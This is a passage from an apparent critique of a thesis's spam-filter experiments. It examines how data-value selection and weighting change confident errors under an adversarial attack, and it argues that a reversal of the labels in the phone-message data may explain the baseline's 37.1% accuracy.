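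| Value-based selection, weighted | 1,795 | 80.6 | 44.8 |

At 0.65, the reduction is now 3% for value-based selection, 8% for weighting and 1% for the combination. Most of the apparent benefit at that threshold came from having fewer correct predictions left to attack. More of the benefit remains at 0.9, with a 22% reduction for the combination and 15% for weighting alone. The combination mainly lowered very high scores, as it did with the film reviews. The attack succeeded on 89% of the correctly labelled messages, up from 86% for the baseline.

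The counts also leave out errors on unaltered messages, which outnumber the reported errors. The baseline made about 3,510 of these errors, and the combination of value-based selection and weighting made about 3,780. The combination's mean confidence was 95.6%, which is possible only if its confidence was above 0.65 for more than 3,000 of those errors. It had 238 fewer unknown unknowns than the baseline after the attack, but it made about 270 more errors on unaltered messages.

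Chen thinks the results suggest that value-based selection can target emails that resemble phone messages. The data values may well have favoured such emails, since the validation set consisted of phone messages. But if the classifier had learned about phone messages from the synthetic samples, its accuracy on phone messages should have risen, as it did for Yoon and colleagues' spam filter.

The baseline's accuracy of 37.1% is strange because, with only two labels, reversing every answer would raise it to 62.9%. The thesis states that 86% of the phone messages were spam, but it may have this the wrong way round, since researchers usually describe this collection as about 87% legitimate messages. With 86% of the messages in one class, at least 2,700 of the baseline's errors must come from that class. Whether the filter mostly let spam through or mostly blocked legitimate messages therefore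 depends on which class is larger.

The label reversal may just be a slip in the text of the thesis. If the labels were also reversed in the experiment, the true accuracy would have been 62.9%, rising to 67.8% with the combined method. The first figure is fairly close to the 68.4% that Yoon and colleagues' filter achieved without data values. Many of the "unknown unknowns" would then be messages on which the attack had corrected a mistake. Reading a few dozen of the messages beside their recorded labels would show which explanation is right. Until someone does so, the email results are weak evidence for or against transfer to a new source.
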